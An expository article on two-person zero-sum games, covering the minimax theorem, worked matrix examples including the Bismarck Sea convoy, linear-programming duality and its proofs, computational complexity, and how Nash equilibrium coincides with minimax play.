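# Zero-Sum Games, the Minimax Value and Nash Equilibrium

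## What a zero-sum game is

A zero-sum game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Two-handed poker is the usual example, but a penalty kick and a convoy trying to slip past bombers also qualify. The theory dates from 1928, when the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which says that every such game with two players and finitely many strategies has a value, an average result that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent the first from exceeding. According to Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the theorem then received little attention until von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their book on games in 1944. John Nash's equilibrium followed a few years later and applies to games of every kind, including those in which the players share some interests.

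### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do in every situation that could arise. Because a plan covers the whole game, even a two-player game with many moves can be treated as a single choice by each player. Each chooses a plan without knowing the other's, and the two plans determine the payoffs.

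Raghavan illustrates this with a small guessing game. One player secretly picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The other guesses until correct, hearing "high" or "low" after each wrong guess, and then pays the picker one unit per guess. The picker has three pure strategies. The guesser has five sensible ones, which differ in the first guess and in what follows it. The payoff matrix, also known as the normal form of the game, has one row for each of the picker's plans and one column for each of the guesser's:

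| | 1, then 2, then 3 | 1, then 3, then 2 | 2, then the card that remains | 3, then 1, then 2 | 3, then 2, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pick 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pick 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is the row player's payoff. The column player's payoff is the negative of that number, so one matrix is enough, whereas a general two-player game needs two numbers in each cell. The row player wants large entries and the column player wants small ones.

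Players may also choose at random by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If the row player uses row i with probability xᵢ and the column player independently uses column j with probability yⱼ, the row player's expected payoff is the sum of xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ over all cells, where aᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j. Suppose the picker chooses each card with probability 1/3. A guesser who starts with 2 then pays an average of (2 + 1 + 2)/3 = 5/3, while a guesser who uses any of the other four plans pays an average of 2. Starting with 2 is therefore the guesser's best response, a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy.

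The picker could do better. Against a guesser who always starts with 2, cards 1 and 3 earn 2 units and card 2 earns only 1, so dropping card 2 raises the picker's average from 5/3 to 2. In any game, a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, so it earns less than the best of them unless it puts all its weight on strategies that earn the most. Von Stengel, in *Equilibrium Computation in Games*, states this as the best-response condition: a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy it uses with positive probability is itself a best response.

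A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The picker's even mix and the guesser's habit of starting with 2 are not an equilibrium, because the picker could do better by changing.

Averaging payoffs assumes that players care only about the average. When payoffs are in dollars, a player who would pay to avoid a gamble does not choose by expected payoff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore measured payoffs on a different scale. Suppose a person can rank any two lotteries over outcomes, the rankings never run in a circle, preferences don't jump abruptly when probabilities shift slightly, and mixing both lotteries with the same third one in equal proportion doesn't reverse their ranking. Then each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the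 person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

One can construct the scale from a person's choices. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. An outcome in between gets the number p at which the person is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. From here on, payoffs are utilities in this sense, except where an example uses another unit.

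### Zero-sum, constant-sum and strictly competitive games

Whether the payoffs add up to zero depends partly on how they are measured, since each player's zero and unit are arbitrary. If two parties contest 100 seats and each party's payoff is the number of seats it wins, the payoffs add up to 100 in every outcome, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 50 from each party's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing either party's best responses. Von Stengel shows that adding a constant to every entry of a matrix adds the same constant to every expected payoff, because probabilities add up to one.

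Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number also leaves that player's choices unchanged, but it generally destroys the constant sum. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* describes geometrically the property that survives any such rescaling. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the outcomes of a zero-sum game all lie on a line of negative slope.

A game in which the players' interests are opposed is called strictly competitive, a term that can be defined without mentioning sums. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, defines it as a game in which, whenever the players move from one pair of mixed strategies to another, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Every zero-sum game meets this condition, and some writers have treated strictly competitive games as a wider class. The game theorist Robert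 Aumann asserted in 1987 that they are equivalent to zero-sum games, but he gave no proof, and textbooks repeated the claim without one.

Adler and colleagues supplied the proof in 2009. Let A be the matrix of the row player's payoffs and B the matrix of the column player's losses. If the game is strictly competitive, then B = λA + μ in every cell, for some positive λ and some constant μ. So changing the zero point and unit of one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum.

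Their combinatorial argument starts by rescaling both matrices so that the entries of each run from 0 to 1. Strict competition guarantees that the 1s are in the same cells of both matrices, and so are the 0s. If the matrices still differ somewhere, take the cell where they differ most. Shifting probability gradually from a cell with a 1 to a cell with a 0 produces, at some point, a mixture that gives the row player the same payoff as that cell. By strict competition, the column player's loss must also be the same. The difference between the matrices, averaged over the mixture, would then have to equal the largest difference anywhere, which is impossible because the mixture puts some weight on a cell where the difference is zero.

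Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace the idea to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook and prove a more general version. Their version also covers games with infinitely many strategies, provided that players can mix strategies and that a mixture's payoff is the probability-weighted average of its strategies' payoffs. They also warn that players can rank every pair of pure outcomes in opposite ways and still rank some mixtures the same way.

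A game can be zero-sum in dollars but not in utility. Suppose two people have $100 each, and each may call heads, call tails or decline. When both call, one player takes all the money if the calls match, and the other takes it if they differ. If either declines, no money changes hands. Suppose also that both are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the dollars they end up with. Winning is then worth about 14.1, keeping the $100 is worth 10, and losing is worth 0, so each would give up a sure $100 only for at least a 71% chance of $200. The players rank the definite outcomes in opposite orders. But if both call at random, each has an even chance of 14.1 or 0, an expected utility of about 7.1, and both would rather have declined. This common interest in not gambling means the game is not strictly competitive, and no rescaling of their utilities will make it zero-sum.

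A transfer of money is therefore zero-sum in utility only under further conditions. The standard ones are that each player cares only about their own money and is risk-neutral, valuing every extra dollar equally over the range at stake. Players are close to risk-neutral when the stakes are small. The game also stays zero-sum if one player's fondness for risk exactly mirrors the other's aversion to it, but this can't be relied on.

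Attitudes to risk don't matter when a game has only two possible outcomes, because two points always lie on a line. Von Stengel's penalty kick is an example, if both players care only about whether the ball goes in. The striker's payoff is the probability of a goal, and the goalkeeper's loss is the same number.

### A battle as a matrix

To study a real conflict as a game, an analyst must first construct the table. The best-known attempt to do this for a military decision is by O. G. Haywood, an American officer who began the work as a student at the Air War College in 1950. *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) analyses two decisions of the Second World War, one of them from the Battle of the Bismarck Sea.

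In early 1943 the Japanese were about to send a troop convoy from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. It could pass north or south of New Britain. George Kenney, who commanded the Allied air forces, knew the destination and roughly the date from intercepted messages, but not the route, and had to decide where to concentrate the aircraft. Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, sets out the facts that fill the table. Either voyage took three days. In the north a storm would hide the ships for the first day. If the aircraft were on the wrong side of the island, moving them would cost a day. The entries are days of bombing, which Kenney wanted to maximise and the Japanese commander to minimise:

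| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft concentrate north | 2 | 2 |
| Aircraft concentrate south | 1 | 3 |

If the aircraft are in the north, they lose one day to the storm when the convoy goes north and one day to the move when it goes south. If the aircraft are in the south, they lose both days when the convoy goes north and none when it goes south.

Kenney's worst entry is two days in the row for concentrating north and one day in the row for south. The Japanese commander's worst entry is two days in the column for the northern route and three in the column for the southern. Kenney can therefore guarantee at least two days, and the Japanese commander can guarantee no more than two. The cell where both go north is a saddle point because its entry is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. It is also a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, since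 Kenney would lose a day by switching and the convoy would gain nothing.

Bainbridge reaches the same cell by a different argument, but one step is wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the American commander had no reason of his own to prefer either row, because both add up to four days. Adding up a row treats the two routes as equally likely, which nothing in the problem supports, and the rows differ in their worst cases. Bainbridge's argument for the Japanese side is sound, because the northern route is never worse for the convoy and is better if the aircraft are in the south.

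Both sides did go north, and the Allies sank every transport and half of the escorting warships. This is weak evidence that commanders reason by saddle points, because it is a single case and anyone who expected the convoy to hide in the bad weather would also have sent the aircraft north.

The table also leaves out some considerations, such as the Japanese hope that a northern course would make the convoy look bound for Madang, further up the coast. Days of bombing are utilities only if damage grows in proportion to time, which Bainbridge lists among the things both sides believed. The saddle point doesn't need this assumption. It depends only on how the entries rank by size, so it would stay the same even if a third day of bombing did twice the harm of the first.

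Haywood was interested in the doctrine that American commanders should choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was able to do, rather than what they guessed the enemy meant to do. Haywood saw that this is close to picking the row with the best worst case, and that a matrix lets a commander see the risk of acting on a guess. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, accepts the parallel but thinks the hard part is turning a complicated military situation into sound numbers for the matrix, rather than solving the matrix. Cantwell, an army officer, proposed a ten-step procedure for getting those numbers half a century after Haywood's work.

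### A game with no saddle point

The Bismarck Sea matrix is easy to solve because the two players' guarantees are equal. The lecture notes *Two player zero sum games* define the "gain floor" as the most that the row player can guarantee with a pure strategy, and the "loss ceiling" as the least to which the column player can hold the row player with a pure strategy. The floor is never above the ceiling, because when both players use their safest pure strategies, the resulting entry is at least the floor and at most the ceiling. A matrix has a saddle point exactly when the two are equal.

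Often they are not. Von Stengel's opening example is about as small as a game can be, and it will serve as the running example from here on:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −2 | 2 |

The entries are again payoffs to the row player, who chooses Top or Bottom, while the column player chooses Left or Right. At Top and Left, the row player gets 1, so the column player would switch to Right to reduce the payoff to 0. The row player would then switch to Bottom to get 2. The column player would respond by going back to Left, where the row player loses 2, and the row player would then return to Top. In every cell, one of the players would do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

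The worst entry in the Top row is 0 and the worst in the Bottom row is −2, so the row player can guarantee at least 0 by playing Top. The largest entry under Left is 1 and the largest under Right is 2, so the column player can hold the row player to at most 1 by playing Left. If both play safe, the row player gets 1, but a column player who expects Top will switch to Right and reduce that to 0. The two guarantees differ by 1, and neither player can be sure of getting any of that difference as long as each must choose a single row or column.

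## Why every finite zero-sum game has a value

Mixed strategies close the gap between the two players' guarantees in the running example. With the right probabilities, the row player can guarantee an average payoff of 2/5, and the column player can prevent it from being any higher. By the minimax theorem, the two guarantees are equal in every finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies.

### What each player can guarantee

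The guarantee of a mixed strategy is its expected payoff against the opponent's most damaging reply. For the row player, it is enough to check each column separately, because the expected payoff against a mixture of columns can't be lower than the payoff against the worst column in it. The max-min value is the highest guarantee the row player can get from any mixed strategy. The min-max value is the lowest ceiling the column player can put on the row player's expected payoff with any mixed strategy. A strategy that achieves either player's best guarantee is called a minimax strategy.

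The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, for the same reason that the gain floor never exceeds the loss ceiling. If the row player uses a strategy that guarantees at least u, and the column player uses one that holds the row player to at most v, the expected payoff is at least u and at most v, so u ≤ v.

Suppose one player has to announce a strategy before the other chooses. The row player gets the max-min value by announcing first and the min-max value by replying to the column player's announcement. The min-max value is never smaller than the max-min value, and in the running example it is larger by exactly 1 when the players must announce pure strategies. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values are always equal when the players announce mixed strategies. So for every payoff matrix there is a number v, the value of the game, such that the row player has a mixed strategy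 that earns at least v on average against every column, and the column player has a mixed strategy that concedes at most v on average against every row.

Credit for the theorem was later disputed. The French mathematician Émile Borel published notes in the 1920s that defined mixed strategies and solved some small games, but according to Raghavan, he suspected that games in general might have no value even with mixed strategies. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet presented Borel as the founder of game theory. Von Neumann replied that there could be no theory of games without the theorem, and that nothing had seemed worth publishing until it was proved. Borel therefore has the better claim to the idea of a mixed strategy, and von Neumann to the theorem. Jean Ville gave a simpler proof in 1938, in a volume of Borel's treatise on probability, using a theorem about linear inequalities. According to *The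 equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games* (Adler, 2013), von Neumann and Morgenstern made Ville's theorem the main step of the proof in their 1944 book.

### Solving the running game

Let x₁ be the probability that the row player chooses Top. If the column player chooses Left, the expected payoff is x₁ − 2(1 − x₁), or 3x₁ − 2. If the column player chooses Right, it is 2(1 − x₁), or 2 − 2x₁. The guarantee is the smaller of the two:

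| Probability of Top | Left pays | Right pays | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 4/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 9/10 | 7/10 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As Top becomes more likely, the payoff against Left rises and the payoff against Right falls, so the guarantee is highest where the two payoffs are equal. Setting 3x₁ − 2 equal to 2 − 2x₁ gives x₁ = 4/5. The row player's minimax strategy is (4/5, 1/5), and it guarantees 2/5.

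For the column player, let y₁ be the probability of Left. The row player's expected payoff is y₁ from Top and −2y₁ + 2(1 − y₁), or 2 − 4y₁, from Bottom. The column player minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, which happens at y₁ = 2/5, where both are 2/5. The column player's minimax strategy is therefore (2/5, 3/5). Since the row player can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/5 and the column player can prevent anything higher, the value is 2/5. The row player's maximin strategy and the column player's minimax strategy also form a Nash equilibrium.

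Randomising protects a player only if the probabilities are right. Tossing a fair coin to choose between Top and Bottom guarantees only −1/2, which is less than always playing Top guarantees.

The player also doesn't need to keep the probabilities secret. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2023) allows the opponent to know the mixed strategy but not the pure strategy drawn from it. A column player who knows that the row player uses (4/5, 1/5) cannot gain from this, because Left and Right both concede 2/5 on average. A column player who could see the draw would answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, and the row player's average would fall to 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × (−2), or −2/5. If the game is repeated, each draw must also be independent of the earlier ones. A row player who kept repeating four Tops and then one Bottom would have the right frequencies, but an opponent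 who noticed the pattern could predict every move.

The card-guessing game also has a value, which is 9/5 guesses. Raghavan shows that the picker can guarantee this average by choosing cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. The guesser can hold the average to 9/5 by starting with 2 with probability 3/5, trying 1 then 3 with probability 1/5, and trying 3 then 1 with probability 1/5. The guesser never goes through the cards in order, up or down, because either plan takes 2 guesses on average against the picker's minimax strategy.

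### The theorem as a pair of linear programs

In small games one can find the solution by making the payoffs equal. A more general method is linear programming, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each player's search for a minimax strategy is a linear program. The row player wants the largest u such that every column pays at least u, and the column player wants the smallest v such that every row pays at most v. In the running game, the programs are:

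| | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise u | minimise v |
| Payoff constraints | x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ u and 2x₂ ≥ u | y₁ ≤ v and −2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ v |
| Probabilities | x₁ + x₂ = 1, neither negative | y₁ + y₂ = 1, neither negative |

These programs are duals of each other. The dual of a maximisation problem is the problem of finding the combination of its constraints that gives the lowest upper limit on the objective. In the row player's program, multiplying the first payoff constraint by 2/5 and the second by 3/5, then adding them, gives 2/5 x₁ + 2/5 x₂ ≥ u. The left side equals 2/5 because the probabilities add up to 1, so u ≤ 2/5 for every mixed strategy the row player could choose. The multipliers 2/5 and 3/5 are the column player's minimax strategy.

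The same argument works for any matrix. We multiply the constraint for each column j by a nonnegative weight yⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and add the resulting inequalities. The sum of the left sides is the row player's expected payoff when the column player mixes with probabilities yⱼ. This payoff is an average of the rows' expected payoffs against that mixture, so it is at most the highest of them. The lowest limit that can be proved this way is therefore the smallest v for which some mixture of columns keeps every row's expected payoff at or below v, which is the optimal value of the column player's program.

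The minimax theorem now follows from the strong duality theorem of linear programming. If a program and its dual are both feasible, meaning that each has a solution satisfying its constraints, then both have optimal solutions with equal values. Both players' programs are feasible because any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints if u is low enough in one program or v is high enough in the other. So the largest u equals the smallest v.

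The hard part is proving strong duality. The usual proof relies on a lemma that Gyula Farkas published in 1902. By Farkas's lemma, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution in nonnegative numbers, then some weighted combination of the inequalities is a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The proof combines the constraints of both programs with the requirement that the maximum be at least as large as the minimum. If this system had no solution, the weights given by Farkas's lemma would contradict either the feasibility of the two programs or the fact that the maximum never exceeds the minimum.

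### Proofs that do not assume duality

Lynn Loomis published a proof in 1946 that needs neither duality nor Farkas's lemma. Von Stengel thinks it should be the standard textbook proof. The proof is by induction on the number of rows plus the number of columns. A game with one row and one column has a value. For a larger game, the proof assumes that every smaller game has a value. Let u and v be the best guarantees of the row and column players, and let x and y be their minimax strategies.

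If every column gives a payoff of exactly u against x and every row gives exactly v against y, then the expected payoff when x meets y is both u and v, so u = v. Otherwise, some row gives less than v against y, or some column gives more than u against x. The two cases are symmetric, so suppose some row gives less than v against y.

Deleting that row leaves a smaller game, which by assumption has a value w. The row player can guarantee w in the original game by ignoring the deleted row, so w ≤ u. Now suppose w < v. The column player could then mix y with a small amount of the minimax strategy from the smaller game. Each remaining row's payoff would be a weighted average of a number no larger than v and a number no larger than w, so it would be less than v. The deleted row's payoff was already less than v, and a small enough change would keep it there. Every row's payoff would then be less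 than v, which contradicts the choice of v as the lowest possible ceiling. So w ≥ v, and since w ≤ u ≤ v, all three numbers are equal.

In the card game, the deletion step can remove the columns for the two plans that the guesser never uses. With either plan, the guesser would lose more than 9/5 against the picker's minimax strategy, so deleting both columns doesn't change the value.

Raghavan gives a different proof, using a method due to Nash. It starts from any pair of mixed strategies. The probability of each row that would give a higher expected payoff than the current one increases by the difference, and the row probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The same is done for each column that would give the column player a smaller expected loss. This rule turns each pair of strategies into another continuously, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem every such rule leaves at least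 one pair unchanged.

If the adjustment leaves a pair of strategies unchanged, no row gives more than the current payoff. The current payoff is an average over the rows played with positive probability, so at least one of those rows gives no more than the average and gets no addition. The rescaling would reduce that row's probability, and so change the pair, if any other row got an addition. The same reasoning applies to the columns, so neither player can improve on the current payoff, which is therefore the value of the game. Unlike a proof by linear programming, this one gives no method for finding the pair, but Raghavan points out that it extends to more general games.

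### How hard the value is to compute

Equalizing payoffs is easy once one knows which strategies to use, but finding those strategies is hard. Raghavan presents a theorem that Lloyd Shapley and R. N. Snow proved in 1950, which reduces the problem to a finite search. After adding a constant to the payoffs if needed to make the value nonzero, one can find a pair of minimax strategies by taking some square block of the matrix and solving the linear equations that give all its rows and columns the same expected payoff. If the payoffs are fractions, the value is therefore also a fraction and can be stated exactly. But the number of square blocks grows quickly, from 184,755 in a 10-by-10 matrix to about 138 billion in a 20-by-20 matrix.

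Linear programming avoids this search. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the row player's program has only m + 1 unknowns and n payoff constraints. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves any linear program in polynomial time, so the time needed to solve a game exactly grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its matrix, including the digits of the payoffs. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that the ellipsoid method is only weakly polynomial: longer numbers in the program increase both the number of arithmetic steps and the work in each step.

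One of the main open problems in optimisation was whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, in which the number of steps depends only on the numbers of unknowns and constraints. The AI company OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026. Gil Kalai (2026) describes it, among other AI-driven results, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. A matrix game can therefore be solved in a number of arithmetic steps that is polynomial in the numbers of rows and columns, however many digits the payoffs have.

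In practice people often use Dantzig's simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the set of feasible solutions, improving the objective as it goes. OpenAI proved on the same day that in some such sets the shortest route between two corners is longer than any polynomial in the number of constraints and unknowns. A simplex method that visits only corners therefore can't run in polynomial time in every case. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, expects this to matter little in practice. Huiberts quotes an AI's estimate that the number of dimensions of the smallest set in the proof is a 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros. Practical versions of the method also change the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version of this kind runs in polynomial time.

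These limits are all stated in terms of the size of the matrix. A game with many moves can have too many complete plans for anyone to write the matrix down.

### From games back to linear programs

Anyone who can solve linear programs can solve zero-sum games. The converse took much longer to establish. In October 1947 George Dantzig, then developing linear programming, described his ideas to von Neumann, who responded with what Dantzig later called an "eye-popping" lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that the duality theorem was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Any two theorems are logically equivalent, so von Stengel takes the conjecture to mean that one can prove each theorem by applying the other to a suitable matrix.

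Dantzig published a proof of the missing direction in 1951. Take a linear program that maximises c·p subject to Mp ≤ b, where p is a list of nonnegative unknowns, M is a matrix, and b and c are lists of numbers. Its dual minimises b·q subject to Mᵀq ≥ c, where q is also nonnegative and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Dantzig combined both programs into one game, using a matrix that, according to *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024), he credited to the mathematician Albert Tucker:

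| | q | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **q** | 0 | M | −b |
| **p** | −Mᵀ | 0 | c |
| **t** | bᵀ | −cᵀ | 0 |

A mixed strategy in this game consists of the probabilities in q and p, one for each unknown in the two programs, and the probability t of one extra strategy. The two players have the same strategies and exactly opposite payoffs, so the value is 0. A minimax strategy for the column player keeps the payoff in every row at or below 0, which means that Mp ≤ tb, Mᵀq ≥ tc and b·q ≤ c·p. If t is positive, dividing p and q by t gives feasible solutions to both programs. Both solutions are optimal because b·q ≤ c·p and the maximum can't exceed the minimum. If b·q is strictly less than c·p, then t must be 0 and at least one of the programs has no feasible solution. The proof doesn't cover the remaining case, in which t is 0 and b·q equals c·p, because the strategy then gives no information about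 the linear programs.

An example from von Stengel shows how this can happen. Maximise p₂ subject to p₂ ≤ 1, with a second unknown, p₁, that affects nothing. The answer is obviously 1. Dantzig's game for this program is:

| | q | p₁ | p₂ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **q** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **p₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **p₂** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **t** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that always draws. Playing q, p₂ and t with probability 1/3 each is a minimax strategy, and dividing by t gives the right answer, p₂ = 1. But always playing p₁ is also a minimax strategy, since it never loses, and it has t = 0, so a correct solution of the game may give no information about the linear program. Changing the numbers slightly does not reliably fix this. If the objective is p₂ plus a tiny positive multiple of p₁, the program no longer has a maximum, because p₁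 can grow without limit.

Dantzig pointed out the gap himself. Later textbooks filled it by proving that some minimax strategy always avoids the uninformative case, as Raghavan's chapter does. Adler objected that this proof depends on a version of Farkas's lemma, which proves strong duality without any game. Von Stengel agreed, and showed that the assumption Dantzig needed implies Farkas's lemma.

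Adler repaired the argument in 2013 in two ways. The first adds a constraint that limits the sum of the unknowns to a number so large that it can't rule out every solution. In the resulting game, t is always positive. The second method needs no such limit. Whenever a game gives an uninformative answer, that answer identifies unknowns to eliminate, which leaves a smaller game to solve. With n unknowns, this takes at most n games. Adler also proved Farkas's lemma from the minimax theorem through a series of older results on linear inequalities, beginning with Ville's.

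Adler's proof that a single game solves the linear program uses strong duality itself. To avoid this, *A canonical game* (Brooks and Reny, 2023) constructs a game in which one player tries to exhibit optimal solutions to the program and its dual, and the other tries to prove that there are none. The paper shows, using only elementary algebra, that every equilibrium gives either a pair of optimal solutions or a proof that none exists. Strong duality then follows immediately from the minimax theorem.

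Von Stengel got a similar result by adding one row to Dantzig's matrix. The new row has 1 in every column except t, where it has −K for some large number K. In the example, a column player who always plays p₁ now loses 1 to the new row, so that is no longer a minimax strategy. With K = 3, the mixture of q, p₂ and t still concedes nothing, because the new row's expected payoff against it is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3.

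These conversions also show that games are as hard to solve as linear programs. Adler pointed out in 2013 that a strongly polynomial algorithm for zero-sum games would give one for linear programming.

The equivalence holds only partly for more general problems. Dimou (2023), in *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs*, studied a wider class of optimisation problems and the corresponding games. For this class, duality still proves the minimax theorem, but the minimax theorem fails to prove duality in one case, which can arise only when the value of the game is zero.

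## How Nash equilibrium and minimax play coincide

In a zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are minimax strategies, even though the two concepts are defined differently. A player can find a minimax strategy by comparing worst cases, without predicting what the opponent will do, whereas an equilibrium depends on both players' strategies.

### The proof in both directions

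Let v be the value of the game, x a minimax strategy for the row player, and y one for the column player. The row player's expected payoff is at least v if the row player uses x, and at most v if the column player uses y, so it is exactly v when they use both. Neither player can gain by switching alone, because the payoff is still at most v if only the row player switches and at least v if only the column player does. The pair (x, y) is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

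For the converse, suppose that x and y form an equilibrium in which the row player's expected payoff is w. The column player has no better reply to x than y, and in a zero-sum game a better reply would lower the row player's payoff. So no column gives the row player less than w against x, which means x guarantees w. Similarly, no row gives the row player more than w against y, so y holds the row player to at most w. The row player's best guarantee is therefore at least w, and the lowest ceiling the column player can impose is at most w. Since the best guarantee never exceeds the lowest ceiling, both equal w. So w = v, and x and y are minimax strategies.

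Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum Games*, make a similar argument. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, proves the converse by supposing that the row player's strategy is not minimax. If the row player earns less than v, a minimax strategy would do better. If the row player earns v or more, the column player has a reply that would bring the payoff below v. In both cases one player would gain by switching, so the strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

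Showing that minimax strategies form an equilibrium requires the minimax theorem. In the running game, the two pure-strategy guarantees differ, so the safest pure strategies are not an equilibrium. The converse, that equilibrium strategies are minimax strategies, can be shown without the theorem. An independent proof that an equilibrium exists, such as Nash's fixed-point proof, therefore also proves that the game has a value.

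### Interchangeable strategies

It follows at once that all equilibria of a zero-sum game pay the same. It also follows that one can take the row player's strategy from one equilibrium and the column player's from another, and the result is again an equilibrium, because both are still minimax strategies. This matrix has several equilibria to combine:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
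| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 0 | −1 | 5 |

The four cells where rows 1 and 2 meet columns 1 and 2 are all saddle points with value 1. If the row player aims for the equilibrium at row 1, column 1, and the column player aims for the one at row 2, column 2, they end up at row 1, column 2, which is also an equilibrium.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) called a game "solvable" if its equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, and noted that two-player zero-sum games always are. He also gave an example that is not solvable, in which each of two players gets 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. This fits drivers choosing a side of the road. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash.

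Each player's minimax strategies in a zero-sum game also form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two minimax strategies is also a minimax strategy. If two strategies each earn at least v against every column, so does any mixture of them, because its payoff is a weighted average of theirs. In the matrix above, the row player can mix rows 1 and 2 in any proportion but can't put any weight on row 3, because that would bring the payoff against column 1 below 1. The column player can likewise mix columns 1 and 2 freely. Nash proved that in any solvable game each player's set has finitely many corners, so a finite list of strategies is enough to describe all the equilibria.

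The road game has three equilibria. In the third, both drivers toss a fair coin, so they crash half the time and average −4.5 each. The coin toss is also each driver's minimax strategy, because it guarantees an average of −4.5 whatever the other does, whereas always keeping left risks −10.

### What a player can do without

In a zero-sum game, a player can choose an equilibrium strategy without predicting what the opponent will do or agreeing with them on which equilibrium to play. The chapter *Strictly Competitive Games* points out that a player doesn't even need to see the opponent's payoffs, as long as the player knows that the two players' interests are opposed.

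Equilibrium strategies can still differ in how much they earn when the opponent makes a mistake. Rows 1 and 2 both guarantee 1, but if the column player mistakenly plays column 3, row 2 earns 3 and row 1 earns only 2.

Secrecy is unnecessary too, since a minimax strategy keeps its guarantee when the opponent knows the probabilities. Without the zero-sum condition, announcing a strategy can change what a player ought to do. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give this example, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

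| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player does better with a than with b, whichever column the other player picks. The column player expects this and picks c, so each gets 1. Now suppose the row player can commit publicly to playing b slightly more than half the time and a otherwise. The column player's best reply is then d, and the row player averages close to 2.5. In a zero-sum game, a player who commits first to an optimal mixed strategy has the same expected payoff as when both players choose optimally at the same time.

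The same table shows another way general-sum games differ. In a strictly competitive game, taking away one of a player's options never raises that player's equilibrium payoff, a result Osborne and Rubinstein leave as an exercise. Here, losing option a raises the row player's payoff from 1 to 2, because the column player then answers b with d.

The software used to plan police patrols at Los Angeles airport and assign air marshals to US flights assumed that attackers had watched the patrols before choosing a target. These games are not zero-sum, so the best patrol could have depended on whether attackers were watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of these games, including the airport's, the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, and equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Some games that are not zero-sum therefore share these properties with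 zero-sum games, but this has to be proved case by case.

### Value and equilibrium as separate ideas

Nash presented equilibrium as a generalisation of von Neumann's solution for zero-sum games. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, argues that the two are separate ideas, neither of which reduces to the other. The value is about what one player can secure alone, while an equilibrium is a property of the players' strategies taken together. The argument uses a game from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in which the two come apart:

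| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time, the column player chooses Left a third of the time, and the row player averages 2/3. But the row player's even mix guarantees only 1/2, because the column player could always choose Right. Choosing Top with probability 1/3 guarantees the row player 2/3 whatever the column player does. The column player can likewise guarantee its equilibrium payoff of 1/2 by mixing evenly instead. Sorin therefore sees no strong reason to use the equilibrium strategies if the game is played once. However, the strategies that guarantee these payoffs do not form an equilibrium, because the row player could answer the column player's even mix with Top and average 1.

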